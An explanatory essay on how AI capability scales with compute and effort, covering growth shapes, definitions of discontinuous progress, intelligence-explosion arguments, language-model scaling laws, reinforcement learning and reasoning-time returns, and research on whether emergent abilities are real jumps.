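# Why AI capabilities may not grow in proportion to effort, and whether to expect sudden jumps

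## What it means for AI progress to be linear, accelerating or sudden

Companies and research groups build artificial intelligence (AI) systems using computing power, data and researchers' labour, which together make up the effort behind a system. Capability is what the finished system can do. Nobody observes it directly, so people infer it from measures such as a chess rating, an exam score or the share of programming tasks the system completes. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on how capability responds to effort. If each extra unit of effort adds less capability than the one before, AI may improve slowly even while spending rises sharply. If each improvement helps produce the next, or if an obstacle suddenly disappears, the same spending could bring change faster than anyone can prepare for.

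Much of the current debate concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a passage of text. Training starts with a huge collection of writing, cut into short pieces. The model predicts the next piece, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually follows more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and by rewarding it for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. The model answers each request piece by piece, and its owner can run as many copies at once as the available computers can hold. Extra effort can go into a bigger model, more text, a better training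 recipe, or more computing time for each answer.

### Four shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount every year. It grows logarithmically when each gain of the same size takes longer than the last by a fixed factor. It grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor every year, so its doubling time stays constant. It grows hyperbolically when its doubling time shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity on a definite date. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbola can only describe growth until some limit slows it.

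| Shape | Rule | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 7 | Year 15 | Year 15.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | each gain of 1 takes twice as long as the last | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Linear | gains 1 a year | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16.9 |
| Exponential | doubles every 3 years | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 32 | 39 |
| Hyperbolic | doubles after 8 years, then 4, then 2, then 1, and so on | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 16 | 160 |

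For seven years the hyperbolic row is the slowest of the four and would have looked stagnant to an observer. It catches up with the linear row in year 15, then grows tenfold in the next eleven months. Yet the same formula produces the whole row (16 divided by the number of years left until year 16).

The table has years along the top, but it could equally have units of effort, and mixing up the two causes much confusion. If a test score rises by one point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and developers increase computing power tenfold every two years, the score grows logarithmically with effort, which means steeply diminishing returns. Yet it rises linearly over time, by half a point a year, for as long as developers can keep multiplying their spending.

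The choice of measure can change the picture just as much. Suppose a system works through long tasks step by step and makes a mistake on 10% of steps in its first year, 1% in its second and 0.1% in its third. Its accuracy rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, so progress seems to be slowing. But the average number of steps it completes before its first mistake rises from about 10 to 100 to 1,000, so progress seems to be accelerating. Progress can also be called steady, because the error rate falls by the same factor each year. All three descriptions are correct. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading group's guide to the book *Superintelligence*, made a similar point about computers. A more powerful machine might compute twice as many square roots in the same time, yet predict the weather only a fixed number of days further ahead. It could be called twice as clever or cleverer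 by a constant amount, and neither answer is privileged. A claim that AI capability "is exponential" therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

Whether growth looks steady or sudden also depends on the length of the record. *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), gives figures for the world economy. In early human prehistory, productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to feed one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and in the industrial era it takes ninety minutes. The economy seems to grow at a modest, even pace over a working life, but explosively over the whole record. Bostrom reads the record as a sequence of distinct growth modes, with sharp changes of pace when agriculture and then industry arrived, though a single long acceleration could look much the same over such a long period.

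### What counts as a jump

A steep curve can look like a break, so the word "sudden" needs a stricter test. A workable one comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work). A discontinuity, or jump, occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above what an extrapolation of past progress would predict. The size of the jump is the number of years that earlier progress would have needed to produce the same gain. In the paper's example from computer chess, the top rating on the SSDF list, a long-running Swedish rating of chess programs, rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress at the previous rate.

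That is a respectable jump, but it is smaller than the jumps of more than about ten years' progress that AI Impacts considers rare in technology generally. How much a jump matters also depends on what is being measured, and this one had no major consequences outside chess.

The definition leaves room for judgement, as AI Impacts acknowledges, because someone has to decide how to extend the old trend. Suppose a measure goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then 16. A forecaster who had extended the trend at its average past gain would count the last step as more than three years of progress at once, while one who had noticed the doubling would record no discontinuity. People may remember many AI advances as breakthroughs because they were extending a straight line through a trend that was already curving.

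If progress is measured by how many of something exist, the first working example represents infinitely many years of progress, because the count had always been zero. AI Impacts excludes these cases on the sound reasoning that if the new thing were important, some older, broader measure should also jump, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The first AI system to do a task therefore doesn't count as a jump merely because no earlier system did it. Whether it counts depends on how well people or cruder tools were already achieving the same end.

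This definition helps separate three claims that people often merge when discussing AI. The first is that progress will jump, departing from its own trend. The second is that progress will be fast but continuous, so that a year brings what used to take ten, but along a curve that an attentive observer could have drawn beforehand. The third is only that very capable AI will arrive early, say within the decade. Any of these can be true without the others. AI could reach human level in 2030 through unremarkable yearly steps, or in 2090 through a single leap after decades of disappointment. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the rest. For example, a short run of impressive results is evidence about the arrival date, but if those results fall on the old trend line, they are, if anything, evidence against a jump.

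The difference between fast, continuous growth and a sudden jump matters because it affects how much warning people get. When growth is fast but continuous, somewhat weaker systems come before the powerful ones, so people can see what is coming, though the warning may be uncomfortably short. A large jump may skip those weaker systems. AI Impacts links discontinuities to the possibility that one party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and that a single deployment is especially important. Plans built around such events make much less sense if no jump is coming.

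Existing vocabulary does not help much here. Bostrom classifies the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence (a system far beyond any human) by how long it takes. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But a takeoff lasting six months could continue the earlier trend or break from it.

"Hard takeoff", another common phrase, is ambiguous in a different way. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) tried to clear up the ambiguity by splitting the idea into two hypotheses. The first is sudden emergence, which Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* describes as a trajectory of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a leap to extremely capable ones. The second is an explosive aftermath, which Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes as a discontinuity from AGI rather than to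 it. The first highly capable system may have arrived by any route, but extremely rapid improvement to superintelligence follows. The argument that some crucial insight is still missing, and that everything will work once somebody finds it, supports sudden emergence. The argument that capable machines will take over the work of improving machines supports an explosive aftermath, and is compatible with a long, gradual and visible approach to AGI.

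### From Good's argument to Bostrom's equation

The oldest and best-known case for an explosive aftermath comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1966). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, often dated to 1965, he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the argument repeats. If people built the first such machine, and it can build something better than the best that people can build, then it can build something better than itself. The same holds for each successor.

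If its premises are true, this argument shows that each machine is better than the last, but not how much better or how long each step takes. If the first redesign raises intelligence by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and each later gain is half the one before, the improvements never stop, but together they raise intelligence by only about 21%. For an explosion, either the gains must not shrink this way or the steps must get shorter.

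Chalmers treats the shortening of the steps as a separate idea, the speed explosion. He quotes a version from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked the essay obsolete. In this version, computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are themselves programs running on the computers, each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which adds up to four years. This is the hyperbolic growth shown in the table. Chalmers grants that physical law would stop the process before speed became infinite, but he sees no reason to think the limit is anywhere near human level.

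To get from these possibilities to an expected pace, one has to say how hard improvement is and how much effort goes into it. Bostrom writes the relation as a fraction:

**Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of optimization power. It can rise as designers use up the easy gains, but it can also fall. Bostrom illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle, in which the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy to place because few gaps remain.

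Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until someone says how to quantify its terms, and *Superintelligence 6* calls it true by definition. Both descriptions are fair. Anyone who knows the effort and the rate of improvement can calculate the recalcitrance, so no observation could contradict the equation. It is useful because it makes people state which part of the fraction, effort or recalcitrance, they expect to change.

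Bostrom divides optimization power, the effort that goes into improving a system, into contributions from the system itself, its project and the rest of the world. At the start, nearly all of it comes from people. The crossover is the point at which the system contributes more than everyone else combined. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, is constant and the system does all the work on itself, its rate of improvement is proportional to the level it has already reached, so growth is exponential.

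In Bostrom's more dramatic example, recalcitrance equals 1/*I*, so it falls as intelligence, *I*, rises. With a constant human effort *c*, the rate of improvement is *cI*. Growth is then still exponential, and he sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, also equal to *I*, the rate becomes (*c* + *I*)*I*. At the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, total effort is twice the human effort, and the next doubling takes 7.5 months. The formula reaches infinity 18 months after the crossover. Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and it depends entirely on the assumed fall in recalcitrance. It also doesn't produce a jump if the system's contribution grows gradually from almost nothing, because total effort then grows gradually too and the curve only steepens. AI Impacts similarly argues that feedback in general would make each step only a little faster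 than the last, although such growth could come to feel like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

It is easy to underestimate how far an organisation can be from the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop exists but is far too weak to notice. It would begin to matter only if the company's products did a large part of its employees' work.

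More effort doesn't reliably produce faster progress either. The same guide uses renewable energy as a test case, which its author chose before knowing how the figures would look. Government funding rose steeply around 1980 after the oil crisis, yet several measures of the technology's progress continued in almost straight lines, with little visible relation to the funding. One example compared by eye is weak evidence, and research can take years to produce results. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that a surge of effort must bring a surge of progress.

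Some of the mechanisms people propose for AI raise the numerator, effort. These include AI systems that do AI research and the rush of money and talent that Bostrom expects once a system shows spectacular promise. Other mechanisms lower the denominator, recalcitrance. Finding a missing insight might make everything after it easy, and an AI that had just learned to read well might absorb centuries of existing human writing in weeks. Computing power is harder to classify. Buying more of it is effort in the everyday sense, but Bostrom counts it under recalcitrance because plentiful spare hardware makes a finished program easy to improve simply by running it faster or in more copies. Training on text that other AI systems have written could lower recalcitrance if it supplies good new material, or raise it if it degrades what the models learn.

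Feedback through the numerator compounds, so it tends to bend the curve upward for as long as it lasts. A stock of unused writing or idle computers tends to give a single boost, which could produce a real jump followed by a return to the earlier pace. Bostrom thought both effects would probably arrive around human level, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he acknowledged that nobody had yet measured recalcitrance at that level. Researchers have since measured much of the recalcitrance curve for one kind of effort, training language models, and found that it rises.

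## Why ten times the training does not give ten times the ability

That curve tracks only the model's prediction error, which researchers call loss. At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually follows, then average the results over a large sample of writing that the model never saw in training. A perfect predictor would score 0. A score of 2 means that the right piece typically got a probability of about 14%. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that describes how loss falls as effort rises.

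### The formula

The usual form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out, is:

**L(C) = E + A / C^α**

L is the prediction error, and C is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. E is the floor, the error that would remain however much compute the developer used. Some error has to remain because nobody can predict every word with certainty, such as whether an author will write "big" or "large". A is a constant that depends on the units and on the efficiency of the training method. Only the term A / C^α can shrink, so it is the reducible part of the error, and the exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly it shrinks as compute increases.

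Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute multiplies C^α by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, so the reducible error falls by about 11%. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains. To halve the reducible error, C^0.05 has to double, so compute has to grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The table shows how much reducible error remains, from a starting value of 100, for this exponent and for a larger one.

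| Training compute | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | ×1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 100 | 89 | 79 | 71 | 50 |
| α = 0.15 | 100 | 71 | 50 | 35 | 13 |

Both exponents come from well-known experiments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They found an exponent of 0.050 for compute, and some of their trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Their formula has no floor, so it treats all of the error as reducible, although they noted that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero.

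Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, did fit a floor. They trained over 400 models and split the reducible error into a part due to limited model size and a part due to limited text:

**L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28**

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of training text. When a developer splits a compute budget between the two as well as possible, the formula implies a compute exponent of about 0.15. At that exponent, halving the reducible error takes about a hundred times the compute, compared with about a million times at an exponent of 0.05.

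But the larger exponent applies to a smaller quantity. For Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their formula, the predicted error is about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ten times the compute would remove about 0.07, less than 4% of the total, whereas Kaplan's formula predicts a reduction of 11%. If the floor of 1.69 is the unpredictability of human writing, that 0.07 is more than a quarter of the error Chinchilla could still eliminate. But the floor is an extrapolation that nobody has observed, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, challenged the confidence intervals around the fit.

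### Bigger models or more text

The two groups also gave different advice on how to use additional compute. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of training text. A developer with ten times the compute can therefore train a model ten times as big, use ten times as much text, or choose something in between. Kaplan and colleagues favoured a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times.

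Part of the disagreement came from the training schedule. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to the weights gradually as training nears its end, which improves the final result. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, this made short runs look worse than they would have on a schedule of the right length, and so understated what a model could learn from less text. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reported an experiment that came close to Kaplan's result by matching the original batch size, schedule and way of counting weights. The older law was evidently a fair description of a particular training recipe, so none of these exponents should be assumed to hold for every recipe.

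Developers can get a noticeably better model from the same compute by dividing it differently between model size and training text. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above Gopher, and because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run. But the new balance made further growth depend more on the supply of text, which is limited.

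Recent work keeps the general shape but relies less on a single exponent. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted a floor plus two power-law terms to models of up to 2.6 billion weights, so the effective exponent changes with scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the law a local empirical model, because different ranges of experiments can have different slopes. Neither gives any reason to expect ten times the improvement from ten times the compute.

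People also use "diminishing returns" in two senses. In the ordinary sense, each addition of training compute helps less than the same amount did before, which has been true from the beginning. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* uses the phrase only for results worse than the known power laws predict. A headline about scaling "hitting a wall" could refer to either, but only the second would be a new development.

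### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have shifted a growing share of their effort to reinforcement learning and reasoning time. Reinforcement learning rewards a model during training for solving problems with checkable solutions. Reasoning time, also called inference compute, can be increased by the developer or user to let the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

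*How Well Does RL Scale?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in October 2025, compares the returns from reasoning time and reinforcement learning. It uses two charts that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A hundredfold increase in reasoning time raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

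A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning gives the model so little feedback. The model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas ordinary training corrects it at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation.

Poor returns did not matter much while reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute. If it uses 1% as much compute as the main training run, ten times as much of it raises the total by only 9%. Once the two use the same amount, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord took a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that the company had reached that point. He also estimated that matching a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI used roughly a hundred times more compute, would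 take about 1,000 times more reasoning time or a million times more reinforcement learning. He offers this as an educated guess, and concludes that the period when reinforcement learning could improve models with little extra compute is nearly over.

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, accepts part of this. Where a model can solve a task at all, extra reasoning time often does seem the more efficient option. But OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and there are only a few data points. The slope also depends on the method: in one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one. Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one and eliminate the disadvantage that Ord measured.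 According to a commentary on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), much of that year's research tested minor changes at tiny scales, often with conflicting results. Ord's ratio is probably right for the early reasoning models but a weak guide to later ones.

Reasoning time, unlike training, has to be paid for at every use. A company can spread the cost of training over millions of customers, but an answer that needs 30 times as much reasoning costs about 30 times as much each time. Epoch AI argues that these costs fall quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and a newer model matched that score with 5 million that December. The cost fell by two-thirds, even though each token cost more. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability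 falls five- to tenfold a year. A task that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it might cost $500 two years later.

An AI can also cost more to run because it is doing larger tasks. Suppose an AI does an hour's work for $1 where a person would charge $50, and its successor does ten hours' work for $10 where a person would charge $500. The bill has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs 2% of what the person does. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that performance gains should be attributed to longer reasoning only if the AI's cost rises relative to a person's, since only that brings AI closer to being uneconomic. It tentatively suggests that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, but its charts use invented data to explain the distinction. Ord had looked for evidence that costs were growing faster than the size of the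 tasks, and reports in Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that he found only weak evidence of a noisy trend. Nobody has yet settled the question with good cost data.

### How capability can still rise quickly

AI has still improved fast because effort grew faster than returns shrank. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord cites estimates that the compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year. Over ten years, that is a millionfold increase, enough to halve the error even at an exponent of 0.05. By the same estimates, better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, which has the same effect as tripling the compute.

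Researchers multiply physical compute by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it to get effective compute. This has grown by a factor of about 4 × 3 = 12 a year. At that rate, the millionfold increase takes about five and a half years instead of ten. As in the earlier test score example, progress stays steady only while effort keeps multiplying.

Ord argues that algorithmic improvements lower the constant A but leave the exponent alone, so each further gain still needs the same multiplication of effort. That may be too strong. Ferbach and colleagues tested a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and found that a well-tuned standard one needed up to 40% more compute to reach the same error. The new optimizer's advantage grew with model size across the models they tried, which had up to 2.6 billion weights. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates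 that the compute saved by switching from Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's also depends on the size of the budget. Some improvements therefore change how returns scale, though nobody has shown that they could turn a small exponent into a large one.

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ a good deal, partly because they hold different things constant. The threefold figure comes from work that mostly measures how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same prediction error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead holds capability constant, as measured by combined scores on 38 tests, and its estimates are "higher, but broadly consistent with prior work". Test scores can reflect improvements that prediction error misses, such as better examples in the later stages of training. They can also make a model seem more efficient than it would be on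 unfamiliar work, because AI companies commonly pay for training data that looks practically identical to popular tests, according to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*.

Epoch AI's estimate, a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year, is higher still, but besides better algorithms it includes cheaper hardware, techniques for running models faster, and distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one's output. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper but does much less to create new ones. Epoch also warns that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on tests and can be more brittle elsewhere. The lower estimates are the safer starting point for forecasting what the best systems will be able to do, while the higher ones are more relevant to forecasting how soon an existing ability becomes cheap.

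In the discussion with Tremlett, Ord predicted in February 2026 that the boost from adding compute would become perhaps half as important as it had been since 2020, with appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards. He allowed that some new way of using compute might take over, as successive chip technologies did for Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser computer chips. His forecast could come true even if the scaling laws hold, because the next tenfold increase in compute could become too expensive to buy.

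### From prediction error to useful work

Even a perfect forecast of the error would leave out most of what people want to know. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose by a steady 0.55 units a year on their combined scale. They then compared this scale with the models' time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Every extra 0.55 units went with a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, so the same progress was linear on the combined scale and exponential when measured by time horizon.

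Revenue is even less directly tied to prediction error. OpenAI published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled every year, and presented the growth in compute as a driver of the growth in revenue. Ord suspects instead that growing revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. Still, he accepts that practical value may grow much faster than error shrinks. A slightly more reliable model may be worth far more if it becomes reliable enough that customers can stop checking its work.

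Gopher and Chinchilla show that the error is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. By Hoffmann's formula, their errors were about 1.99 and 1.94, so the typical probability of the right next token rose only from 13.6% to 14.4%. Nobody could have predicted from those figures that the exam score would rise by more than 7 points, or which subjects would improve.

The error is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any given skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a calculation, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% probability to giving it 90%. The model is now fairly dependable at arithmetic, but its average error has fallen by only 0.0045, a small fraction of the drop that ten times the compute would bring. So the error could follow a smooth curve whether the skill arrived gradually or all at once.

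## How steady improvement can produce sudden new abilities

Many test results do look as if a skill arrived all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathers dozens of examples and defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It plots models' test scores against the compute used to train them. Typically, the scores stay close to what random guessing would earn until some critical scale, then rise well above it.

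On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, when the scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models also rose sharply, but only at 68 billion weights and with about five times the compute. On the MMLU exam, models with around 10 billion weights or fewer scored no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its intermediate steps before answering) beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion weights.

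The flat part of such a chart can mislead people into thinking that scaling will fail. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google later trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, without making that change, and it scored above chance.

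The charts make the jumps look more sudden than they are, however, because each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. Performance on Word in Context improved somewhere between the PaLM model with 62 billion weights and the one with 540 billion, which used about ten times as much compute. If leading developers increase compute fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The ability may have grown gradually across that range, but the chart has no points in between to show it.

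### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Many tests give no partial credit, so a model must get all five tokens of a five-token answer right to score anything. If each token is right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all *L* tokens of an answer right is *p*^*L*.

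| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer right, 5 tokens | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% | 95% |
| Whole answer right, 20 tokens | 0.0001% | 0.004% | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% | 82% |

Accuracy per token rises by nearly equal amounts across the table, but the model seems unable to produce correct 20-token answers until the last two columns. Small tests make the improvement look even more sudden because they miss early progress. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

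Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of cut-off. A model may steadily raise the probability it gives to the correct option, but its answer is marked wrong until that option becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but the measured result jumps from 0 to 1 when that score reaches a pass mark.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, the ability seemed to emerge suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to change to correct them, the improvement became smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models were above chance under the original scoring.

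They then looked at claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% of the claimed cases used either exact matching or multiple-choice grading. That percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two methods, because common methods will appear often in any set of results. The rescored arithmetic is stronger evidence because only the scoring changed.

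Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tests, the models' prediction error for the correct answer fell as the models grew, even while their scores stayed flat. But the researchers couldn't predict from the smooth fall in error at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that emergence appears in classification tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

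A jump can matter in practice even if it has been called a mirage. A calculator that gets four digits out of five right is useless, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters to its owner. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that some apparent jumps are predictable from a better measure. A forecaster who tracks only complete answers will be surprised when the calculator becomes useful, but could have predicted it by tracking accuracy per token.

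### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Changing the scoring doesn't remove every jump. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of various sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' test scores with their prediction error instead of their size. Models with the same error got about the same scores, whether they were large models early in training or small ones trained on far more text.

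Du and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as the error fell on eight of their twelve tests. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems. On these, models did no better than chance until their error fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. Du and colleagues repeated the MMLU and C-Eval comparisons using the probability the model gave to the correct option, which has no pass mark. This probability also improved only after the error crossed the threshold.

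Another measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. But a model can improve its score by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at choosing the right ones. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% to a wrong answer scores 2, while one that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, even though it is only guessing. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's apparent jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, so that part of their evidence may partly reflect models becoming less overconfident.

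The figure of 2.2 applies only to the text and tokens that Du and colleagues used. The curve also bent and then climbed gradually, rather than jumping straight to mastery. Someone extrapolating from the flat part would have failed to predict the bend but would then have had some time to notice it.

Chance can produce a sharper jump in ability. A training run starts from random weights, and researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained small models from hundreds of random starts (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025). They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

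At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that largely succeeded and one that largely failed. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose it was 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability requires the third size. Another researcher, using different random starts, might put the threshold somewhere else.

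The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring method alone did not create them. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. For example, no model with fewer than three layers succeeded, and some successes appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

The researchers found the same split in a language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights, then retrained it on different mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 sets of random starting weights for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, and with more than 20%, all of them scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing.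 A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10%. Because the experiment mostly measured how well partly randomized models relearned an answer format, it is better evidence of how a jump can arise than of how often large models make one.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model. They used the Pythia family, whose developers published copies of each model saved throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. For a long time, the model gave the correct token a very low probability. The probability then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, a gap of at most 1,000 steps in a run of 143,000. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, and some small models never learned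 the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at each of the two largest sizes, all ten runs succeeded.

The sudden jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens will influence a prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and another located the part of the sequence to copy. Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version of the model saved just before it. This restored most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that the obstacle had been learning which tokens to attend to.

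These results partly support both sides. An individual model can acquire a skill abruptly, even on a continuous measure, but the chance that a model will acquire it changes smoothly with size. That smooth change is less reassuring for a company that trains one very large model, because the company can't average the result over hundreds of attempts.

Some jumps may be predictable from changes inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starts. Each learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. An attention head that looks at the previous token formed first, typically 975 steps before the ability appeared, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would learn early and which late. The overall prediction error ranked the models equally well, but typically only 50 steps ahead.

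Howe then fixed his forecasting rule in advance and applied it to 20 new models with a different design or a different artificial language. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them. But he also built a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for another purpose, and made the full ability impossible to learn. The early sign still appeared in all ten runs, and combining it with a second sign eliminated these false alarms. This is one researcher's work on tiny models, and it concerns an ability whose inner workings researchers already understood. They lack that understanding for most of the abilities that people would want warning of in a large system.

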